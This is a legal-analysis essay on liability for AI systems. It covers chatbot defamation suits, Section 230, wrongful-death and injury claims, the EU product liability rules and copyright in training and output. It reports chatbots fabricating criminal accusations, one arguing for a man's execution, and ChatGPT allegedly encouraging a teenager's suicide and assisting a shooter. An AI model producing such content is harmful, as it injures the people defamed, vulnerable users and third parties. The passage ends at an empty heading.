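Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey asked in *Remedies for Robots* (2019) what a court should order once the victim has won. Damages are supposed to discourage bad conduct, but punishing a company does less good if its engineers did nothing wrong in any ordinary sense, so Lemley and Casey suggested focusing less on moral guilt and more on compensation. They were particularly doubtful about injunctions because, unlike an order to a person, an order about a robot has to be translated into code. If the system learned its behaviour from data, even its designers may not know which change would produce the result the judge wants.

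Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is about professionals who rely on AI, such as a doctor who follows a diagnostic program. When the program errs, the doctor may have acted reasonably, because she could not have spotted the mistake. Selbst expected injured people to lose regularly in such cases, as errors that were once someone's fault became statistical certainties built into the tool. Courts usually adapt negligence law as they learn how a technology works, but he doubted they could do so here unless legislatures required AI systems to be transparent and interpretable. He thought other kinds of regulation might protect victims better.

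### Walters v. OpenAI

The first well-known American test began in 2023, when a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

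Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's accusation against Walters. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokesmen. He also knew that ChatGPT made things up, and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* notes that the version Riehl was using had an information cutoff earlier than the filing of the lawsuit it was supposedly summarising. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

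A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) lists three grounds. First, the court held that the summary had no defamatory meaning, because Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing actual facts, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood it that way. Second, it held that Walters could not prove fault. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Third, it held that he could not recover damages, because he had suffered no actual loss and did not qualify for the kinds of damages that require none. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) and Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*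 (2025) both stress that the court considered how the particular reader would have understood the output.

That makes the ruling on meaning fairly narrow. A reader with no inside knowledge might well have believed the summary. OpenAI's warnings may stop a careful reader from being misled, but they don't help someone in Walters's position if a less careful reader repeats the story to his employer.

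The ruling on fault applies more widely. Walters argued that a prudent company would not release a system that invents accusations against people. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, however much care it had taken to reduce errors, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. The error was a known statistical property of the system and OpenAI had worked to reduce it, so nobody was at fault. Selbst had described this outcome five years earlier, though he was writing about patients.

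Vladeck's remedy would have helped Walters, but an American court probably could not have applied it. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault, at least where the subject is of public concern. That rule comes from the First Amendment, so it protects developers only if the First Amendment covers what their chatbots produce. If a chatbot's sentences are not speech, as Salib argues, a legislature could in principle make developers pay for every false accusation their systems produce.

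### The Starbuck suits

Unlike Walters, Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had a history of complaining to the company. He sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case after a settlement in which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google.

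The following allegations come from *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). In December 2023 Starbuck found that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would, on request, argue for his execution. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help, but in February 2024 she wrote to him that she had failed and had resigned. Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He sued over 22 outputs, all dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of rape and stalking, and claims that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order, had pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg, and had an ex-wife, who does not exist.

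Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google on 24 July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that he suffered damages, that Google acted with actual malice, or that anyone else received the outputs. For its motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide that. She relied partly on Starbuck's account of two people who had asked him about the claims when considering whether anyone else had received the outputs. One of them believed, because of a Google chatbot, that Starbuck had been at the Capitol.

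The ruling is modest because a complaint survives in Delaware if it is reasonably conceivable that the plaintiff could win, an easier standard than in federal court. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports the judge's view that the early stages depend on ordinary defamation precedents, although the case may eventually require her to address new issues.

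Notice is likely to be one of those issues. OpenAI could not have known that ChatGPT would invent a story about Walters, because nobody had told it of one, but Google heard repeatedly that its systems were inventing stories about Starbuck. Volokh proposed in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a company should have to act once someone alerts it to a specific falsehood, much as a newspaper should. Starbuck's list shows that this is harder for an LLM, because Google's systems kept composing new falsehoods, and the judge did not know which statements his letters had identified. A company that knows its model tends to defame a man does not obviously "know" that a particular new sentence is false. Calo's satirical Twitter bot raised a smaller version of the same difficulty.

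A company also can't remove a false statement from a chatbot by deleting a single line of code. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT would break off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT wrongly described him as a convicted criminal. OpenAI was apparently filtering the names. Such a filter blocks the false statement, but it also blocks true statements about Hood and anyone who shares his name. Lemley and Casey had warned that orders to change a learning system would produce crude results of this kind, though OpenAI acted without an order.

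Some of the opportunism that Balkin expected has come from the plaintiff. Starbuck alleges that Google engineered its AI to damage its political opponents, and that 2,843,917 users received false statements about him. He got both claims from Google's chatbot, and Google pointed out that he is relying on the same chatbot he calls unreliable. Judge Adams let the allegations stand, and Claims Journal quotes her refusal, before any evidence is in, to rule out that the system can "review and understand its own programming". That is generous, because an LLM produces statements about its makers' motives the same way it produces any other statement. Google's records may show how many people saw the outputs, but the chatbot's figure is poor evidence, however exact it looks.

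### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that came from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT composed the accusation that Walters had embezzled money, which no web page had made before. On a plain reading, OpenAI was at least partly responsible for creating it.

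One argument for immunity is that everything in an LLM's output derives from text other people wrote, and that the user asked for it. This has some force when a chatbot quotes or closely paraphrases a real page, much as a search result does, but little when the system invents the facts. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

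Companies were slow to use Section 230 as a defence in chatbot cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported in October that nobody had yet invoked it in the suits over chatbots and teenagers. OpenAI did so in November, among its defences to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The courts in *Walters*, *Garcia* and *Starbuck* did not rely on Section 230 in their decisions.

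Pleading Section 230 alongside the First Amendment is somewhat awkward, because the immunity requires the words to be someone else's information, while the constitutional defence requires them to be expression that belongs to the company or that its users have a right to receive. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and the two defences do not strictly contradict each other if the company relies on its users' rights, but pleading both is still close to the manoeuvre Balkin described.

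Calo thought Congress would struggle to extend immunity like Section 230's to machines that cause physical harm, and he was probably right. But Section 230 reached its limit sooner than he expected, because it doesn't protect a company from liability for text that its own system writes.

### Deaths and injuries

The Raine family sued in San Francisco in August 2025, and the coordinated California cases against OpenAI now include many others. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits in San Francisco Superior Court. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that ChatGPT had persuaded his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of the words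 "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. As of 1 December, according to the same report, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

The plaintiffs claim that text on a screen caused physical injuries. The economic loss rule does not help OpenAI, because they are not suing over lost money or files. OpenAI's better argument is the one that the mushroom book's publisher won with, that words and ideas are not a product.

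One suit closely resembles the mushroom case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The mushroom encyclopedia printed the same mistake in every copy, whereas the pastor got answers to his own questions about his own symptoms. A judge could still treat ChatGPT as a very large reference book and dismiss his claim. But the court in the 1991 case distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. An LLM that answers a medical question could plausibly be classed with either the books or the charts, much as it could fall on either side of Wu's test for speech.

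The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University test foreseeability most directly because the gunman was the ChatGPT user, not the victims. None of the victims had accepted ChatGPT's terms or read a warning, so the reasoning that defeated Walters does not apply to them. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that the survivor's suit names more than a dozen affiliated companies besides OpenAI. DeBois (2026), in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, identifies her as a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack. In the widow's case, OpenAI denies that it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn. If it also relies on the First Amendment defence that the widow opposes, it will be claiming constitutional protection for its side of a conversation it denies knowing about.

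OpenAI may well win on the question of duty. American courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, and the main exceptions involve a special relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient who threatens somebody. Whether running a chatbot creates such a relationship is a new question, and neither Calo nor Balkin raised it. They wrote about machines that did the damage themselves, rather than machines that advised a person who then did it.

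### How unforeseeable the harm really is

Foreseeability in tort concerns the general kind of harm, so a railway can be liable for a passenger's fall without having been able to predict which passenger would fall. OpenAI cannot know in advance what ChatGPT will write to a given teenager, but it can measure what kinds of conversation take place. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Having published that figure, it would struggle to argue that further conversations of this kind were unforeseeable, although it may still dispute that its answers made anything worse.

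OpenAI's response to the Raine suit included "unforeseeable use" in a list of ways the boy had misused the product. Calo feared that this argument would defeat victims. It looks weaker for a mass-market chatbot than for the clever household robot he had in mind, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users encounters most unusual situations every week, while a household robot encounters few. Causation will probably be the harder dispute in these cases, because a jury has to decide whether a young person would have died without the chatbot, without hearing from the person who could best explain.

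Balkin's worry about many hands has also turned out to matter less than he expected, at least for ChatGPT. One company trained the model, runs it on computers it controls, changes it when it likes and keeps records of conversations, so a plaintiff has an obvious defendant. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer carelessness from the accident alone, but it usually requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Calo doubted that victims of robots could use the doctrine for that reason. The developer of a closed chatbot comes closer to exclusive control than the hospital full of robots in his example. Balkin's picture of layers added by strangers is accurate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

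State governments have meanwhile avoided several of these difficulties. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims echo ones that Meta had recently settled. Florida's earlier suit, which Dickerson covered, rests on consumer-protection law. A state suing for deception does not usually have to show that a particular statement caused a particular death. At We Robot in 2015, Woodrow Hartzog proposed consumer-protection law as the natural starting point for robots, and his proposal has held up better than much of the tort scholarship.

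Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. Bloomberg Government lists it alongside a California law requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. Congress took the opposite approach in 1996, when it gave online services immunity for content posted by others.

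### Europe's answer

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

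A new Product Liability Directive passed in October 2024. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. It treats software as a product whether it comes on a disc or runs in the cloud, which closes much of the gap that Calo identified in American law. The manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness, even for defects introduced by later updates under its control. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

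Victims still have to show a defect, so the directive gives them less than Vladeck wanted. But a court may presume the defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely. This partly addresses Selbst's concern, though he wanted lawmakers to make the machines interpretable, and the directive instead shifts some of the burden to the manufacturer when they are not.

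European law also leaves unclear whether a company is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her skin, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The preamble to the new Product Liability Directive keeps this rule by excluding information as such, including the content of e-books. ChatGPT is software and therefore a product under the directive, but a company can still argue that a wrong answer is only information. The directive does not make clear whether a court should treat bad medical advice from an LLM more like a fault in a program or a misprint in a newspaper.

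The directive does not help Walters or Starbuck because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, and leaves harm to reputation to national law. The withdrawn proposal might have helped people like them, since it covered fault-based claims more generally.

### The four tests

The scholars anticipated both problems, but defamation more fully than injury. Calo described a program that libels people without its author intending it to, and Balkin wrote plainly that AI agents would defame people. The scholars also foresaw machines that would hurt people in ways nobody had planned, but not machines that would do so through conversation, and nothing in their work resembles the case of the gunman at Florida State.

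Embodiment failed as a framing because what mattered was physical harm to the victim, not whether the machine had a body. Calo was right, though, that courts take bodily harm more seriously than lost data, and the deaths are a large part of why the California suits have gone so far. Emergence held up in part. It describes Google's difficulty with Starbuck very well but exaggerates how surprised a company with hundreds of millions of users can be. Balkin's point about opportunism held up, though plaintiffs are opportunistic too.

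No American legislature has adopted Vladeck's proposed rule for unexplained accidents or Selbst's proposed interpretability requirement, and no court has yet decided a case under the European directive, which loosely resembles both. Selbst's forecast that victims would lose under negligence law has one clear confirmation in *Walters*, though the plaintiff in that case had also suffered no loss.

American judges have so far decided these cases under existing law. Adams wrote that she was resolving Google's motion on established defamation caselaw, and the Georgia court applied the ordinary elements of the tort. Scholarship had more influence in Brussels, where an expert group made up largely of law professors advised the Commission in 2019 to ease the burden of proof for victims of new technologies and to keep manufacturers responsible for products they continue to control. The new directive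 includes both ideas. The professors were mostly European specialists in private law, and the We Robot circle had little visible part in the work.

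## Copyright in machine output and in training data

Balkin expected companies to take credit for a machine's valuable output and to disown the machine when it infringed a copyright. Under copyright law, who owns what an LLM writes, if anyone, is a separate question from whether its developer may copy other people's works to train it. Copyright gives authors control over original expression, such as the words of a novel or the notes of a melody. It does not cover ideas, facts or style, and nobody infringes by arriving at the same words independently.

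Legal scholars wrote far more about who owns machine output than about training on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office was worrying in the 1960s about how to register works that people had made with computers, and law professors wrote about ownership for decades. Few of them wrote about training before 2016, and none of the fourteen We Robot papers that describe a chatbot's problems deals with it. Litigants have focused more on training. The leading American case on who owns output concerns a single picture, while copyright owners had filed over 70 infringement suits against AI companies by the end of 2025, according to *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, a review by the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholder group.

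### Four answers on ownership

In *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* (1986), Pamela Samuelson considered whether ownership should go to the machine, the programmer, the user, the programmer and user together, or nobody. She ruled out the machine because copyright exists to encourage creation and a machine needs no encouragement. Programmers already earn money from the program, she argued, so giving them every work it produces would pay them twice. She chose the user, who runs the program and is most likely to bring the result to the public.

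Annemarie Bridy's *Coding Creativity* (2012) starts from the idea that human creativity also follows rules, so works by software are less alien than they look. But the software, though in fact the author, "has no legal personhood", as she put it in a passage Calo quotes. Bridy suggested extending the doctrine of work made for hire, which already treats an employer as the author of what an employee writes on the job, so that copyright in a program's output would go to a person behind the program.

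In *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work* (2016), James Grimmelmann argued that the puzzle over computer authorship was a mistake. He reasoned that people write programs and people run them, so a poem generator differs from a word processor only in how much each person contributes. Courts have long experience of sorting out contributions, and naming the computer as author would hide the people who did the work.

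Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo's *Authors and Machines* (2019) gave the most exact test of authorship. It defines an author as someone who conceives a work and controls its execution, as a sculptor does when foundry workers cast a statue to her design. Someone who uses a machine only to carry out their own plan is therefore an author, and so is a designer whose machine produces only what he built into it. The paper also describes machines whose output depends on both designer and user, where the designer does not know what users will ask for and the users do not know how the machine will carry out the request. If neither contributes enough to be the author alone, and they are not collaborating, the result has no author and anyone may copy it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo saw no need for a new kind of right to protect such works unless someone could show that creators needed the incentive.

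### Thaler's picture and a cat in a robe

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine. Calo mentioned it in 2015 because it had reportedly devised a patentable toothbrush. In 2018 Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the machine as its sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 2023, a federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a year later.

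Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the appeals court, relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that make no sense for an author with no lifespan, family or signature. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a surviving spouse and children, and an owner must sign to transfer it. Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, had answered that this doctrine determines who owns an existing copyright and cannot create one. Bridy had recognized that the existing statute did not treat machine output as work made for hire and wanted Congress to amend it, which Congress has not done.

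Thaler v. Perlmutter is narrower than its fame suggests. Thaler told the Copyright Office that no human had contributed to the picture. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and run the machine, but the appeals court declined to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Office. The courts therefore rejected only the machine as author, a candidate Samuelson had already dismissed in 1986, and did not rule on her preferred candidate, the user.

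In January 2025, the Copyright Office published a report on whether AI output can be copyrighted, which concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. Its example was a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe that reads the Sunday paper and smokes a pipe. The resulting picture had many features the prompt had not specified, including a human hand on the cat. In the Office's view, the user supplied an idea and the system determined how it was expressed. Writing more prompts does not change this. Jason Allen said he had written at least 624 to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but the Office had already refused to register the parts that Midjourney generated. He sued in 2024. A person can own her own text if it is still recognisable in the output, a creative arrangement of generated pieces, or her own substantial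 changes to them.

The Copyright Office's position is close to Ginsburg and Budiardjo's. It bases authorship on control and accepts that a fluent, valuable work may have no author. Grimmelmann was right that the machine is not the author, but he expected lawyers to be able to trace a work back to somebody's contribution, which is harder when nobody chose the sentences.

OpenAI's terms of use are consistent with Samuelson's rule that the user should own the output. Samuelson thought a programmer did not need these rights, and OpenAI voluntarily assigns all of its rights in the output, "if any", to the user. In the United States there may be no rights to assign. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court went further and held that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion owned the copyright in it.

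The Office's rule depends on applicants' honesty, because they must disclose AI-generated material and an examiner usually cannot tell whether a person wrote a given chapter. The rule may also become harder to apply as people revise drafts with an LLM over dozens of rounds. The report leaves such cases to individual judgment, which is sensible but gives novelists little guidance.

### Calo's guitarist

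In 2015 Calo acknowledged the work on ownership but thought that "the larger question" would be who is liable when a system that behaves unpredictably infringes a copyright. He imagined a musical assistant that helps a musician play in the style of his favourite guitarist. Anyone is free to imitate a style, but the musician might reproduce part of one of the guitarist's songs without ever having heard it.

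A copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are too similar. A defendant who heard a song and forgot it can still lose, as George Harrison did in 1976 over "My Sweet Lord". Calo's musician never heard the song, but the assistant had it in its training data. Calo asked, but did not answer, whether the musician had created the passage independently or whether the assistant's access counted as the musician's.

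He connected the puzzle to a 2008 case about a cable company whose customers could record programmes on its computers. The appeals court had to decide whether the customer or the automated system had "copied" the programme, and it chose the customer, who had pressed the button.

The hypothetical closely matches the lyrics cases against chatbot companies, with one large omission. Calo asked whether the assistant's access to the song should count against the user, but not whether the company had the right to train the assistant on it.

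### Five forecasts about fair use

Training an LLM involves copying whole works, so in the United States the developer's main defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the work, since creative works get stronger protection than factual ones
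- the amount copied
- the effect on the market for the work or its value

Most writing on training started from the Google Books case, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that this was fair use, although Google had copied each book in full.

In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), Grimmelmann wrote that judges in this and earlier cases had come to treat reading by computers as harmless, so a company could copy a library as long as no human read the copies. He thought this made some conceptual sense, since people write for other people, but he found the results odd because a copyright system that charges humans for reading and lets robots read for free makes humans marginal to it.

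Matthew Sag was the main defender of that pattern. He argued in *The New Legal Landscape for Text Mining and Machine Learning* (2019) that copying is generally fair when it is "nonexpressive", that is, when the copier does not pass the author's original expression on to the public. For example, a researcher who counts the words in a million novels does not give anyone a substitute for reading them. On this account, the market factor almost automatically favours the copier, because copyright does not protect authors against the use of facts about their work.

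In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), Benjamin Sobel doubted that fair use would cover "expressive machine learning", a category that included generating natural language. He reasoned that software that learns from novels in order to write prose uses exactly what copyright protects. If courts rejected the defence, he warned, valuable research might stop or leave the country, but if they accepted it, software might take income from the authors whose work had made it possible. He concluded that the law might need a way to redistribute the gains.

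Amanda Levendowski's *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) argues that fear of lawsuits leads developers to use data that is legally safe but unrepresentative, such as very old books or emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron that became public during an investigation. Applying the fair use factors, she concludes that training on copyrighted works is usually fair use because its purpose is new and the copy does not replace the original.

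Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's *Fair Learning* (posted in 2020 and published in 2021) was less confident about the doctrine and more certain about the policy. A judge who applied the fair use factors mechanically could count it against developers that they copy whole works for profit without changing them. Lemley and Casey wanted judges to ask why the developer copied the works. They argued that copying to learn facts, ideas or patterns, which nobody owns, should be fair, and that nobody could realistically negotiate licences for millions of works. But they thought the question became much harder when a developer set out to imitate expression, such as by training a system to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande.

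Two of the fair use factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, seemed to weigh against developers, since novels are creative and training uses all of each one. Google Books had shown that judges would excuse copying whole creative works if the purpose was new enough. Scholars disagreed mostly about the purpose of training and its effect on the market.

| Author | Purpose | Market |
|---|---|---|
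| Grimmelmann | Courts favour copying that only machines read | Courts see no harm, because no reader is lost |
| Sobel | Doubtful if the machine learns in order to write | Authors may lose income to the machine |
| Levendowski | Favours training | Favours training |
| Sag | Favours training if the public never receives the expression | No harm that copyright recognises |
| Lemley and Casey | Favours learning facts and ideas, harder for imitation | Licensing on this scale is impractical |

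In 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, about a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on a photograph. It held that the foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, so adding new meaning was not enough to tip the first fair use factor in the foundation's favor. That made the developers' best factor less secure than any of these authors could have known.

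### What judges have decided

The first American ruling on training concerned a search engine for lawyers, not a chatbot. ROSS Intelligence's product answered plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. It competed with Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes, above each opinion. A contractor prepared about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its writers took many of the questions from headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued.

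Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left fair use for a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the issue without a trial. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he found for Thomson Reuters on the purpose and market factors, and for ROSS on the other two. He stressed that "only non-generative AI is before me today", which, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, leaves ample room for other developers. He also let ROSS appeal at once because he considered the issues "hard", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*.

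In June 2025 two federal judges in California considered whether training LLMs on copyrighted books was fair use. One of them, William Alsup, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users. Alsup compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He dismissed the concern that training would lead to competing books, saying that the plaintiffs might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

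Alsup reached the opposite conclusion about the more than seven million copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept in a permanent central collection. He held that building this collection was not fair use, whatever the company later did with the books. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so a trial could have been ruinous. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books.

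Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also found the training highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had neglected the most important factor, the market. An LLM can flood the market with competing books even if its output copies no existing book. Chhabria doubted that this would hurt famous authors much, but thought it might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. The thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm but had produced no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the decision as a view that training an LLM is usually not fair use, combined with poor lawyering by the plaintiffs.

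On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling against ROSS, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS's advertisements had compared its product with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, follows her reasoning through the fair use factors. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, but she considered the finished product, which helped lawyers find relevant law just as Westlaw did. ROSS did not need the headnotes because it could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions, and she wrote that "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

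| Ruling | Purpose | Nature | Amount | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | Owner | Copier | Copier | Owner | Not fair |
| *Bartz*, on training, June 2025 | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier | Fair |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier, for lack of evidence | Fair |
| *Ross*, appeal, September 2026 | Owner | Copier, slightly | Owner | Owner | Not fair |

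Alsup's reasoning is very close to *Fair Learning*, down to the comparison with human students. Chhabria turns Sobel's second bad outcome into a legal test, although he would prevent that outcome by denying the defence, whereas Sobel considered redistribution. *Ross* is the awkward case, because the scholarship implied that ROSS had a stronger defence than the chatbot companies, but ROSS lost and they won. ROSS's system wrote nothing and showed users only public court opinions. It was about as nonexpressive as a machine can be, so Sag's theory favours ROSS. Lemley and Casey's test does too, because ROSS wanted to learn what makes a passage responsive to a question.

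One explanation is that ROSS competed directly with the company it copied from, and an LLM seldom competes that directly with any one book. Grimmelmann and Sag based their accounts on search engines and library archives, which rarely compete with the works they copy, so their accounts are little help in assessing a copier that does.

The rulings show little sign of direct influence from these six scholars. The judges argued from precedent, especially Google Books and *Warhol*, and none of them based an opinion on the scholars' work. Lemley was on Meta's legal team in *Kadrey* until he withdrew in January 2025. Sag had more influence in the earlier litigation over scanned books. Two trial judges drew on a brief he had helped write for digital humanities scholars, including its example of using scanned books to trace when Americans began to write "the United States is" instead of "the United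 States are".

### Memorised text

The California rulings depended on the models' output not copying the works they were trained on. Cleary Gottlieb describes the rulings as covering models that "do not substantially reproduce" the works in their training data, but some models do reproduce them.

If a passage appears many times in the data, training can push the probability of each of its tokens close to 1, and the model can then write the passage out word for word when the preceding words make it likely. Engineers call this memorisation. The passage exists only as a pattern across billions of parameters, not as a stored file.

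*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues including Lemley, estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to have at least an even chance of reproducing a passage of 50 tokens. An even chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5), which corresponds to a training penalty of only about 0.014 per token. The model retained little of most books in the study. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of their books.

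Computer scientists knew before 2021 that language models could memorise their training text. For *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted invented secret numbers in training text and measured how readily a model would complete them. In December 2020 they reported recovering more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, including one person's contact details. They were mainly concerned with privacy. Among legal scholars, Calo described the result in 2015 but not the mechanism, and Sobel considered in 2017 that a trained model or its output might itself infringe. The other legal scholars who wrote about training mostly assumed that copying ended when training did.

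In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in reply to simple prompts. The court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies, even though they existed only as numerical values. European law permits copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this covers analysing a work, not keeping it in the model. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training texts and trained the model, while the users had only asked simple questions.

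A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had not argued that the model stored its pictures, so the two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested.

Calo's question about the user is now before an American judge. In March 2026, music publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs by training on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied in April that training is fair use and that its users cause any lyrics to appear in the outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

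The reply about users has some force when a user asks for the words of a particular song, which is much like pressing the record button on a cable box. It has little force when a user asks for a new song on some theme and receives an existing one, because that user did not choose the existing song and, like Calo's musician, may not recognise it.

Lee seems undecided. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at one hearing she appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the claims but let the publishers try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO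 Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

### Appeals and motions still open

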